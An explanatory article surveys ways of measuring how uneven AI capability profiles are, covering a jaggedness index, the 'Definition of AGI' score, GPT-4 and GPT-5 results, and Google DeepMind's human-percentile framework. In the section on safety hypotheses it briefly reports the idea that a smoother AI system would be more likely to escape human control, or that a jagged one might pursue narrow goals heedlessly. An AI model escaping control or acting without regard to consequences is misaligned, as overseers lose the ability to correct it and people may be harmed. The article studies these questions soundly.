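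Averages within a dimension can hide as much unevenness as averages across dimensions. In the digit task, the models that Hou and colleagues tested repeated nine-digit lists correctly 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people. But they correctly reversed three-digit lists only 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people. The digits remained visible to the models, so repeating long lists doesn't demonstrate a large memory. A single score for the task would combine the models' clear advantage in repeating lists with their clear deficit in reversing them. Models' scientific creativity is similarly uneven. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced many ideas in condensed matter physics but fewer in nanoscience, while a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best in neuroscience and was weaker in fundamental physics.

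Random error, by contrast, makes profiles look more uneven than they are. If a model had an 88% chance of answering each AIME question correctly, its score would vary by about 1.3 questions, or 0.36 human standard deviations, from one sitting to the next. With that much random error in each of ten dimensions, a perfectly smooth system would have a measured J of about 0.34. Evaluators can reduce the error by repeating the trials and then subtract what remains.

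*GENSTRAT* (2026), a study of language models playing strategy games, uses a measure that makes this subtraction. It predicts a model's strength in each game from five characteristics of the game, using the model's results in the other games. It then takes the variance of the prediction errors, subtracts the average variance due to random error, and takes the square root. Since the measure counts only departures from the predicted pattern, a model that got steadily worse as games became more complex would not count as jagged. The scale uses the spread of payoffs under random play rather than human scores. Even with the correction, the ranking of models by unevenness was only moderately repeatable. When the researchers split the data for nine models into random halves, the two rankings correlated at 0.57, although both put Llama 3.3 70B first.

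### Other distances from the human average

J leaves out level, so a reader might prefer a measure of how far the whole profile lies from the average person. The simplest is the root-mean-square distance, which is the square root of the average squared z-score. Its square equals J² plus the square of the average z-score, so it combines unevenness and level. The distance is 1.58 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.65 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model's profile is more even, but its higher average z-score puts it slightly further from the average person.

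The lowest z-score is a more practical measure, since it shows how weak the system is at its weakest ability. It rose from −1.02 to 0.47 between the two models. Coey explains in *On Jaggedness* that the worst case matters most when one failure can do irreversible harm, as in a chatbot's conversation with a vulnerable user, while the best case matters most when one success is enough, as in the search for a proof or a new drug. One disadvantage of the lowest score is that adding dimensions can lower it but never raise it. With r = 0.5, a typical person's weakest of ten abilities lies about 1.1 standard deviations below average, so a score that low is not in itself a sign of an unusual profile.

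Neither measure considers whether a combination of strengths is common among people. The Mahalanobis distance, named after the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, does so by using the correlations between abilities. For two abilities with z-scores a and b and correlation r, it is:

D = √[ (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²) ]

With r = 0.5, people who score 1.99 in mathematics average about 1.00 in visual reasoning. A system with the profile (1.99, 1.02) fits that pattern almost exactly, and its distance is 1.99. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at (1.99, −1.02), scores two standard deviations lower in visual reasoning than the average person with the same mathematics score, and its distance is 3.06. If human scores follow the normal curve, about 14% of people have a distance greater than 1.99, but only 0.9% have one greater than 3.06. The root-mean-square distance is 1.58 for both profiles.

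When all pairs of abilities have the same correlation, the Mahalanobis distance has a simple relation to J, as long as no score has been clipped:

D² = N × J² / (1 − r) + N × z̄² / (1 + (N − 1)r)

The first term measures unevenness, and the second measures level. A given J adds more to the distance when abilities correlate more strongly in people, because that much unevenness is then rarer.

The next table shows all of these measures for the two Gemini models and for full marks on both tests. The models' average z-scores and J values are from Morris and colleagues, and the other figures are calculated from their data. The last row assumes an r of 0.5.

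| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average z-score | 0.49 | 1.38 | 2.04 |
| J | 1.50 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Root-mean-square distance | 1.58 | 1.65 | 2.09 |
| Lowest z-score | −1.02 | 0.47 | 1.57 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 3.06 | 2.42 | 2.53 |

The Mahalanobis distance comes closest to measuring how unusual a profile would be in a person, but it needs data that evaluators rarely have. Ten abilities have 45 pairwise correlations, and measuring them requires the same people to take every test. Hou and colleagues could not find a group of people who had done all 13 of their tasks, and the most that any one group had completed was five. In practice, the most useful report would give the full profile, the average, the lowest score and J, plus J for individual people where the same people took every test.

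### Measures on many dimensions

Research that covers more than two dimensions uses different formulas. Hou and colleagues tested 54 open-weight models with 0.36 to 141 billion parameters. For each task, they divided each model's distance from the human average by the human standard deviation. On seven of the 13 tasks, more than 70% of the models were over one standard deviation from the human average. If human scores were normally distributed, only 32% of people would be that far from it. Larger models were not consistently closer to people than smaller ones.

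These distances have no sign, so one standard deviation above the human average counts the same as one below, and J cannot be calculated from them. In a task that requires pressing a key for one colour and holding back for another, people wrongly pressed 21% of the time, while none of the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters ever did. Those models are far from the human average on this task because they make fewer mistakes. The researchers also warn that models look closer to people on tasks where people vary widely or where both groups score near the maximum. Both problems also affect J. Nobody tested people on the text versions given to the models, so some of the distance may come from the change of format.

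*ReLE* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese language models, measures unevenness over 22 dimensions without converting scores to a human scale. It uses the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of a model's scores divided by their mean), with an adjustment for weak models. By this measure, a model with scores of 80 and 40 is as uneven as one with 60 and 30. The measure suits comparisons between models, but it treats differences in test difficulty as unevenness. If people average 90% on a picture test and 20% on a chemistry test, a system with those scores would have a coefficient of 0.64 and a J of 0. An evaluator also cannot simply apply the coefficient to z-scores, because their mean may be zero or negative.

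In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu and Wei (2026) use J for a different quantity, the variance of a model's gains across capabilities during training. They argue on theoretical grounds that training divides a limited budget of updates among capabilities, with the largest share going to those that most reduce the training error. A large variance in gains could accompany either a rise or a fall in the index of Morris and colleagues, depending on which abilities gain most. Between the two Gemini models, for example, the z-scores rose by 0.30 and 1.49, and the profile became smoother because the larger gain was in the weaker ability.

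Two further profiles suggest what the index would have to measure. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a post on LessWrong, reduces benchmark results to four dimensions and places several tiers of people on each. According to the post, models have passed every human tier in scientific knowledge and reasoning, though this may reflect broad recall more than an ability to do science. They have probably passed the average person in fluid intelligence, but not experts, and the best models were about level with a skilled generalist in agentic capabilities in the summer of 2026. The placements are uncertain because four of the ten runs of the statistical model reached a somewhat different solution.

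*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compares AI systems on eight dimensions and finds that their profiles have broadly the same shape but different overall levels. In most systems, factual memory, language and social cognition are among the strongest abilities, and planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when out of sight) are among the weakest. If the same pattern holds on a human scale, J will differ little between systems, and good and poor models will differ mostly in overall level, which J leaves out.

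### Hypotheses about safety and labour

Morris and colleagues propose hypotheses about the effects of AI and hope that researchers will use J to test them. They have no data on these hypotheses yet.

They give two opposing arguments about safety. A system with superhuman coding or scientific ability but little awareness of context might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences, which would make jaggedness dangerous. But a jagged system might also be unable to carry out a long plan that draws on many abilities, so it would still depend on people, and a smoother system would be more likely to escape human control. Which effect dominates presumably depends on which abilities are weak. A weakness in planning limits what a system can do alone, while a weakness in judging consequences makes its actions less safe. J is the same in both cases, so a study that related J alone to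 accidents could find no effect even if both hypotheses were true.

Morris and colleagues also suggest that a large change in J between generations could be an early warning. The Gemini example shows how this warning could be false, because a change of baseline or a test near its ceiling can move J by several tenths. Morris and colleagues put more weight on the general floor of ability, arguing that a higher floor makes dangerous spikes more likely to emerge and easier to combine into a complex attack. The lowest z-score would track that floor more directly than J.

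Morris and colleagues hypothesise that jagged systems will tend to complement workers, because people keep an advantage wherever the system is weak. Smooth systems might have little effect until they become cheaper than people for the same quality of work, and then replace them rapidly and on a large scale. The effect also depends on a system's overall level of ability, since a system two standard deviations below people at everything is perfectly smooth but would replace hardly anyone. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that a jagged system could replace workers in particular sectors if its weakest abilities are good enough and its strongest match the skills a job requires. Testing the hypothesis would therefore mean comparing systems' profiles with the requirements of specific occupations, using workers in those occupations as the baseline.

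## Ten human cognitive abilities in "A Definition of AGI"

Morris and colleagues let evaluators choose the dimensions of a profile, whereas Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take theirs from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive breadth and depth of a well-educated adult. A system's AGI score is the sum of its points in ten domains, and 100% means it has reached AGI. The 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory.

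### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The theory comes from factor analysis. Researchers give many tests to the same people, calculate the correlation between every pair of tests, and look for a small number of underlying factors that could have produced those correlations.

Suppose people take two vocabulary tests and two pattern-puzzle tests. The vocabulary tests correlate at 0.7 with each other, and so do the puzzle tests, but each vocabulary test correlates at only 0.4 with each puzzle test. The higher correlations within the pairs suggest two separate abilities, and the 0.4 correlation suggests that those abilities have something in common. In a simple model, a general factor accounts for 40% of the variation in scores on each test. The specific ability, vocabulary or puzzle-solving, accounts for another 30%, and the remaining 30% is unique to the individual test or due to chance.

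Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges human cognitive abilities in three levels. General intelligence, or g, is at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and visual processing are in the middle, and narrow abilities such as induction, which belongs to fluid reasoning, are at the bottom. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues explain in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) that working memory and processing speed are broad abilities related to fluid reasoning but distinguishable from it. The theory's oldest distinction, which Raymond Cattell drew, is between fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) and crystallized intelligence (knowledge and skills acquired through learning). Evidence from ageing supports this distinction, since fluid reasoning generally peaks and declines earlier than acquired knowledge.

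Critics, including Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom in a 2019 article that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, dispute how many broad abilities the data support. They also question how much a separate score for one of them adds once a psychologist knows the person's general level. If the correlations within the pairs above were 0.45 instead of 0.7, the ability specific to each pair would explain only 5% of the variation, and there would be little reason to report two scores. The number of broad abilities determines how many equal parts an AGI score has. The theory also describes correlations among people, and the abilities of AI systems may not group in the same way.

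### How a system earns points

Three of the ten domains cover learned material (mathematics, general knowledge, and reading and writing), and three cover memory (working memory, long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval). The other four are on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Most domains correspond to one broad ability in the theory, though speed combines three. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of a robot's body.

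Each domain is worth 10 points. Hendrycks and colleagues don't give on-the-spot reasoning a larger weight because, although tests of it predict people's performance on many other tests, the same correlation may not hold in AI systems.

Within a domain, a system earns points by passing thresholds. Mathematics has five topics worth two points each, one for rudimentary ability and one for proficiency, and a score above 90% on the algebra questions of the MATH benchmark earns both algebra points. For science, a system needs the top grade of 5 in two of three subjects on the Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for college credit. Induction is worth four points and is tested with Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. The system takes the test once in words and once in pictures. On each version, it earns nothing below the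 50th human percentile, one point from the 50th to the 90th, and two points from the 90th upwards.

Such thresholds can hide progress. Four points depend on a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions that the system must answer without searching the web. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions. A model that cut this rate to 6% would still get none of the four points.

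The test is a list of tasks with examples and thresholds, and people can grade it by hand. This format makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the exact questions. Hendrycks and colleagues also ask graders to rephrase questions to check for memorisation. They accept that different graders may reach different totals, but they don't report how closely independent graders agree.

### The "well-educated adult"

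No sample of well-educated adults took the full set of tests alongside the models, so the human standard consists of thresholds from many sources. Some are human results from earlier research, such as 86% on a test of logical deduction or a 5.83% word error rate in transcribing clear speech. Others are exam grades, such as a 5 on an Advanced Placement exam, which often puts a pupil at about the 80th percentile or better. Others are round numbers, such as 80% on each of five visual reasoning benchmarks.

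These thresholds are not equally hard for people. According to Khoja and Hiscott, humans average 88.9% on part of one of the five visual benchmarks, so a system could pass that test while doing worse than the average person. But full marks for induction require scoring in the top tenth. Losing a point may therefore mean a much larger shortfall in one domain than in another.

The standard for the whole battery is higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every dimension, not just someone with a degree. About nine in ten people would miss full marks on the induction test alone, because full marks require a score at about the 90th percentile. A system also earns points for generating images and short videos, which people cannot do without tools. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge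 this difference but include the task as a proxy for imagination.

The average graduate would thus score below 100%, and nobody knows how far below. A score of 57% means a system earned 57 of the 100 points, not that it has 57% of a graduate's ability. Testing even a few dozen graduates would give the score a proper human baseline, although some tasks take hours or days, such as watching a three-hour film or remembering a list for two days.

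### GPT-4 and GPT-5 in 2025

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from August 2025.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture (1 of 2) |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction (2 of 4), adaptation (0 of 1) |
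| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Auditory (0 of 2), visual (1 of 4), cross-modal (1 of 2) |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | All three parts |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Fluency (4 of 6), avoiding hallucinations (0 of 4) |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Perception (2 of 4), generation (2 of 3), reasoning (0 of 2), scanning (0 of 1) |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Voice (2 of 3), phonetic coding, rhythm and musical judgement (0 of 1 each) |
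| Speed | 3 | 3 | Seven of ten speed tests |
| Total | 27% | 57% | |

Visual and auditory processing together account for ten of the 30 points that separate the models. GPT-4 scored zero on both because it could not process images or sound. Reasoning accounts for another seven points and mathematics for six. Scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve.

Weak vision lowers scores for several abilities. At least 30 of the 100 points require images, video or sound, including eight of the ten for working memory and two of the four for induction. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on matrix puzzles described in words than on the same puzzles shown as pictures, and that they outperformed most people on the verbal versions. GPT-5 may therefore have lost some of its reasoning points because of poor perception. A blind professor would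 likewise lose all ten points for visual processing and four more for visual working memory, but few people would call her intelligence less general.

The models scored zero on long-term memory storage because their learning stopped when their training ended, so each new session started without anything from the last. Every test in that domain takes place in a new session, after the system has had other experiences. For example, an examiner introduces several fictional people and asks two days later which one was the botanist, or states a preference about punctuation and checks a week later whether the system still follows it.

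Both rows are results from 2025. When GPT-6 Astra appeared in September 2026, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test. The AGI score could serve as one, but the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3 would make little difference to the total, because Hendrycks and colleagues relate that benchmark to adaptation, the skill of working out an unstated rule from feedback, which is worth one point.

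### No credit above the threshold

A system cannot earn more than 10 points in any domain. GPT-5 received all 10 in mathematics for handling competition problems and university calculus, and a model that proved new theorems would receive the same score. In general knowledge, a system that knows two sciences well enough earns as many points as one that knows them all.

The AGI score therefore measures only the part of a profile below the human standard. Suppose one system is exactly at the threshold in all ten domains, while another is at the threshold in five and three human standard deviations above it in the other five. Both score 100%, but if the thresholds are equally hard for people, the jaggedness index J is 0 for the first and 1.5 for the second.

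This is defensible for the question that interests Hendrycks and colleagues. Khoja and Hiscott, who worked with Hendrycks on their article, argue that the distance to AGI depends on where models fall short, and they ignore the areas where models already match people. But an evaluator worried about dangerous strengths needs another measure. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including systems able to engineer a pandemic or attack a power grid. They define these separately because neither requires a high total score.

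The limit is most visible in speed. Khoja and Hiscott describe GPT-5 as much faster than people at reading, writing and mathematics, but it earned only three of the ten points, one each for reading speed, writing speed and arithmetic. It lost the other seven because it was slow with images, sound and the mouse pointer. Time that a model spends "thinking" counts against it, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that GPT-5 often takes a long time in its thinking mode. The result depends partly on the settings, and presumably on the chips that run the model, whereas a person's reaction time is fairly stable.

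### How the total depends on weights and averages

Adding up points lets strength in one domain offset weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain. He argues that human abilities depend on one another and that a complex system is often only as good as its weakest part. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to agreeing. They compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest components, and warn that a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia.

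Fourati uses the generalized mean, in which a single number p controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. For n domain scores s₁ to sₙ, it is:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. With p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. A zero in any domain makes the geometric mean zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5, which each have at least one zero, both score 0%.

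Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, but he replaces each zero score with one millionth because any zero would make the mean zero. Using one thousandth instead would give 31%. His preferred measure averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1 and gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5, and these figures also depend on the replacement value. He notes that GPT-5 Pro scored 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to GPT-5's ordinary average (58% in the version he used). This is weak support for his measure, because percentages on different tests are not in the same units.

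The geometric mean is also too sensitive to small changes near zero. If GPT-5 scored one point out of ten for memory storage, its geometric mean would jump from 0% to 49%, while its ordinary total would rise from 57% to 58%. Two more points for memory would raise the geometric mean by only another five percentage points. The geometric mean is no better than a simple sum for measuring progress, because it scores GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same and then counts a small improvement as half the distance to AGI. It is more useful for showing that a critical ability is missing, though the zero in the profile already shows this.

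The choice of weights also affects the total score, though less. GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points in general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. If those three domains counted for twice as much and the other seven for proportionally less, its total would rise to 74%. If the three counted for half as much and the other seven for proportionally more, its total would fall to 48.5%. GPT-5 would stay ahead of GPT-4 in either case, because it scores at least as high in every domain.

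Adding a new domain can have a larger effect. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory but chooses five domains. It gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability and divides the other half equally among quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal ability. A system without a body could score no more than 50%. GPT-5 would score about 39%, based on its marks for mathematics, reasoning, vision, and reading and writing, and a zero for sensorimotor ability.

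Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate much of this criticism. They describe their weights as one of many reasonable configurations. They also concede that the total could mislead, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. This is sound advice, but journalists and forecasters tend to use a single number. Khoja, for instance, estimates a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model above that threshold could not have amnesia, because even one that scores 96% has lost only four points in total and must therefore have at least six out of ten in every domain.

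### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for using a strong ability to make up for a weak one. Their main example is the context window, the text that a model can take into account at once. If a programmer loads an entire codebase into it, the model appears to remember the project. They count this as working memory and argue that it takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and doesn't scale to tasks that build up weeks of context. A true long-term memory might instead be a small module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as the model gains experience.

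The paper's other example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database or the web and gives the results to the model. This reduces hallucinations, but it hides the model's unreliable access to what it learned in training and its lack of a memory that grows with experience.

The testing rules are meant to keep such workarounds from earning points. The memory tests start in a new session without external tools, and the hallucination test forbids web search for questions such as whether Napoleon ever fought in South Africa. However, a system may use a search engine for questions on current affairs, such as who the president is.

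Whether a workaround should count depends on what the score is for. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether AI systems have the same underlying abilities as people, so excluding workarounds makes sense for their purpose. A patient with amnesia may manage well with a diary, but a neurologist would still record the amnesia. An employer would care more about whether the patient can do the job. People without amnesia also keep notes and look things up, so a ban on tools can make a system look less capable than it is in ordinary use. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled with the settings OpenAI uses in its products.

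The dispute affects at most 14 points of the AGI score, ten for memory storage and four for hallucinations. If workarounds earned GPT-5 all 14, its total would be 71%. Evaluators could report the score with and without the usual tools to show how much a system relies on them.

### The human template

Hendrycks and colleagues base their list on people because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, considers this an advantage because a proponent of the definition cannot change the underlying theory's list of abilities to suit a favoured system. But turning the theory into a score still requires choices, including how to adapt human tests, how to weight the domains, and which senses and memory aids to allow. The paper argues that anyone who reports a score should disclose these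 choices. It also says it is unclear whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their list is not exhaustive and that their examples are in English and tied to one culture. The questions on popular culture are mostly American, so an educated adult in Jakarta might score lower than one in Chicago. The choice of domains is also open to disagreement, since Google DeepMind's later framework also has ten but divides human cognition differently.

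## Human percentiles in Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

Google DeepMind's framework would give one large sample of adults the same tasks as the AI system, whereas the AGI score collects thresholds from many sources. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties and expresses a system's result in each as a percentile of the human sample. The paper illustrates this method with three hypothetical profiles and contains no measurements of real systems or people.

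### Ten faculties, two of them composite

| Faculty | What it covers | Examples of specific abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in sensory information | Counting objects in a picture, locating a sound |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | Speaking clearly, moving a robot arm |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring distractions, noticing a sudden change |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Forming concepts, learning by watching others |
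| Memory | Storing and retrieving information | World knowledge, remembering to buy milk at the shop |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Deduction, analogy |
| Metacognition | Knowing and monitoring one's own thinking | Judging how likely an answer is to be right |
| Executive functions | Directing behaviour towards goals | Planning, suppressing a habit, working memory |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in particular domains | Writing algorithms, predicting how objects will fall |
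| Social cognition | Interpreting social situations and responding to them | Inferring what others believe, negotiation |

Problem solving and social cognition are composite faculties, meaning that each requires several of the other eight at once. Solving a problem, for example, involves perceiving it, recalling relevant facts, planning steps and carrying them out.

Burnell and colleagues draw on brain imaging, studies of patients and laboratory experiments, whereas Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory comes from correlations between test scores. They list attention, metacognition and social cognition as separate faculties, although none of these is a separate domain in the AGI score. They leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want evaluators to measure it alongside accuracy in every faculty.

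How a framework groups abilities can change which weaknesses are visible. The AGI score separates general knowledge, where GPT-5 did well, from the storage of new memories, where it scored zero. Google DeepMind's taxonomy puts world knowledge and memory for events in the same faculty. A system that knows a great deal but can't remember yesterday's conversation could therefore get a respectable memory percentile, and readers would see the weakness only if the evaluator also published scores for specific abilities.

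### From tasks to percentiles

The evaluation has three stages: testing the system, testing people on the same tasks, and placing the system in the distribution of human scores.

For the first stage, each task should target a specific ability, so that a low score identifies a particular weakness. The questions should be held out (kept private), because a system trained on them may recall the answers. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. The tasks should range from ones that are easy for people but hard for AI systems to ones at the limits of human ability. They should also vary in format, because the quirks of one format can raise or lower scores for both people and AI systems.

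In the second stage, people receive the same instructions, examples, response format and tools as the system. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the United States). They want to capture a wide range of human ability, but they limit the sample to these adults because they argue that real-world tasks require knowledge people usually acquire through schooling and by adulthood. Leaving out adults with less schooling presumably raises the median, so a system at the 50th percentile of this sample would probably score somewhat above the median of all adults.

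The framework doesn't specify whether people and AI systems should have the same amount of time. *Grownup AGI*, a blog post written with AI assistance, points out this omission and predicts that people would need longer. The time limit could greatly affect the human baseline, since a person given ten minutes for a planning task may do much worse than one given an hour.

For the third stage, the evaluator needs one score per faculty for every person and system. The simplest method is to combine the results of all tasks in the faculty. Burnell and colleagues suggest an item response model could be more robust. Either way, the evaluator converts the score to a percentile by counting how many people scored lower.

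The framework lists three sources of uncertainty in these scores. Tasks can be uninformative if they are poorly prompted or too similar. Construct validity is weaker if a test fails to isolate the intended faculty or if its questions have leaked into the training data. The third source is randomness, because a system can get very different results when it repeats a task. Google DeepMind's later benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, measures that variation directly (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Repeating a test reduces the effect of randomness but does not fix a test that measures the wrong ability.

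The size of the human sample adds a fourth source of uncertainty. If a system's true position is the 50th percentile, a random sample of 100 people would typically place it anywhere from the 40th to the 60th. With 1,000 people, the range narrows to roughly the 47th to the 53rd. Showing that a system has just passed the median therefore requires a large sample.

### Testing whole systems

Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system as people use it, including any built-in tools, rather than the underlying model alone. They argue that outsiders often can't separate the components, because companies don't disclose how their systems work. Testing the bare model would also reveal little about how the product performs. They add that the human brain has specialised modules too, and nobody tests those one at a time to decide whether a person is intelligent.

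They acknowledge the drawback that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness, just as a person might seem cleverer with a calculator. The effect can be large, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Tools can also change what a test measures. A history quiz tests search skills instead of memory if the system can search the web.

Burnell and colleagues require, at a minimum, that people have the same tools as the AI system. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't restore the original test, because people would then be searching the web too. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the problem by banning search from their hallucination test, but this means testing a system that few customers use. Burnell and colleagues let the designer of each task decide whether to allow tools, so two evaluators could both follow the framework and get different memory percentiles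 for the same product.

*Gubernaut* (2026), a paper about a software layer that regulates an AI agent's simulated emotions, raises a related limitation. A profile of the whole system can't show how much one component contributes. To find out whether such a layer helped, a developer would have to test the system with and without it.

### Above the median in all ten faculties

The three hypothetical profiles correspond to three levels of achievement. A system below the human median in at least one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses" and will probably struggle in some real-world settings. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system above the median in all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half of the sample. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

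A randomly chosen person has a one-in-two chance of being above the median in any one of the ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, the chance of being above the median in all ten would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. This rough estimate comes from a simple model, and Burnell and colleagues don't give one of their own.

Human abilities are correlated, which makes the feat more common. Suppose that scores follow the normal curve and every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5. Each z-score can then be written as the sum of a general part G, which a person brings to all ten abilities, and a part S that is specific to one ability:

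zᵢ = (G + Sᵢ) / √2

G and the ten S values are independent, with the same normal distribution. The person is above the median in ability i if Sᵢ is greater than −G. To be above the median in all ten, −G must be smaller than all ten S values. Each of these eleven numbers is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1 in 11. With the weaker correlation of 0.317 that Hou and colleagues found between two memory tests, the chance falls to about 1 in 25.

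The milestone therefore requires more than a typical person could achieve. If scores in different faculties had correlations of 0.5, ten out of eleven people would be below the median in at least one faculty, and a system with their scores would count as having significant weaknesses. For half of people to pass, the threshold in every faculty would have to be about the 14th percentile.

The calculation also qualifies the claim about matching half of the sample. A system exactly at the median in every faculty outperforms half of the people in each, but that half changes from one faculty to the next. Only one person in eleven would score below the system in every faculty, one would score above it in every faculty, and the other nine would score above it in some and below it in others.

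These odds assume that every pair of faculties is equally correlated. The two composite faculties draw on the other eight, so they probably correlate with them more strongly than 0.5, which would make the milestone somewhat easier for people to reach. But even if everyone above the median in the other eight were also above it in the two composites, the chance of reaching the milestone would be only 1 in 9.

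Requiring a system to be above the median in every faculty may still be the right standard, because Burnell and colleagues want to know whether a system matches the generality of human intelligence, and people achieve much of that generality collectively. For example, someone with a poor memory for faces can ask a colleague who has a good one. A system that met the standard would be at least as good as a typical person at whatever it was asked to do. But the result shouldn't be reported as "as capable as the average person", because the average person wouldn't meet the standard.

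The 99th-percentile standard is far more extreme. If the correlations between faculties were 0.5, about 1 person in 100,000 would reach it in all ten. A system that did so is accurately described as a match for almost anyone, since only about 7% of people would beat it in even one faculty.

### Beyond the best person in the sample

A percentile can't rise above 100, so it can't distinguish between systems that outperform everyone in the sample. In a sample of 1,000 people whose scores follow the normal curve, the best person is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. A system 4 standard deviations above the average and a successor 8 above it would have the same percentile, although the gap between them is larger than the gap between the average person and the best one. Clipping in the jaggedness index has a similar effect, but the limit here depends on who took part.

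A system that outperforms everyone in a sample also may not outperform everyone outside it. If it beats all n people in a random sample, the share of the population that could match it may still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that a system is above the 99th percentile in one faculty would therefore require it to beat everyone in a random sample of about 300 people. For the same confidence about all ten faculties together, a cautious evaluator would want a sample of about 530.

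Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the highest human score in every faculty. They preferred the 99th percentile because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to quantify. A maximum also depends on one person's score in each faculty, and testing more people can raise it but never lower it. The caption to their third hypothetical profile describes a system above the sample maximum, but the text uses that profile to illustrate the 99th percentile. In a sample of 1,000, about ten people would score between those two standards.

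Easy tasks cause the opposite problem. If 30% of people get full marks on a test, the best a system can do is match them and outperform the other 70%. The framework deliberately includes tasks that people find easy, so each faculty also needs some that very few people can complete, or even a system with full marks could fall short of the 99th percentile.

An item response model can still distinguish between systems that score above the best person if the test includes hard enough items. It would give the systems at +4 and +8 different ability scores, although their percentiles would both be 100. Those items are difficult to calibrate, because when no human participant can answer them, their difficulty can be estimated only from AI systems' responses.

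### The competition and the missing profiles

The method needs tests that did not exist when the paper appeared. Burnell and colleagues found useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks were public, so training data could include their answers.

*Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition to fill these gaps on Kaggle, a platform for data science contests. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to build tests for those four faculties or for executive functions. The prizes totaled $200,000, with two awards of $10,000 for each of the five faculties and four grand prizes of $25,000.

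According to the nocode.tech opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, the results came out on 1 June. One grand prize went to the company Eros GenAI for GAUGE, which tests whether models can detect their own uncertainty. The piece also repeats a complaint from Hacker News forum users that an AI had written another winning entry. It doesn't name that entry or give any support beyond their comments, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the tests.

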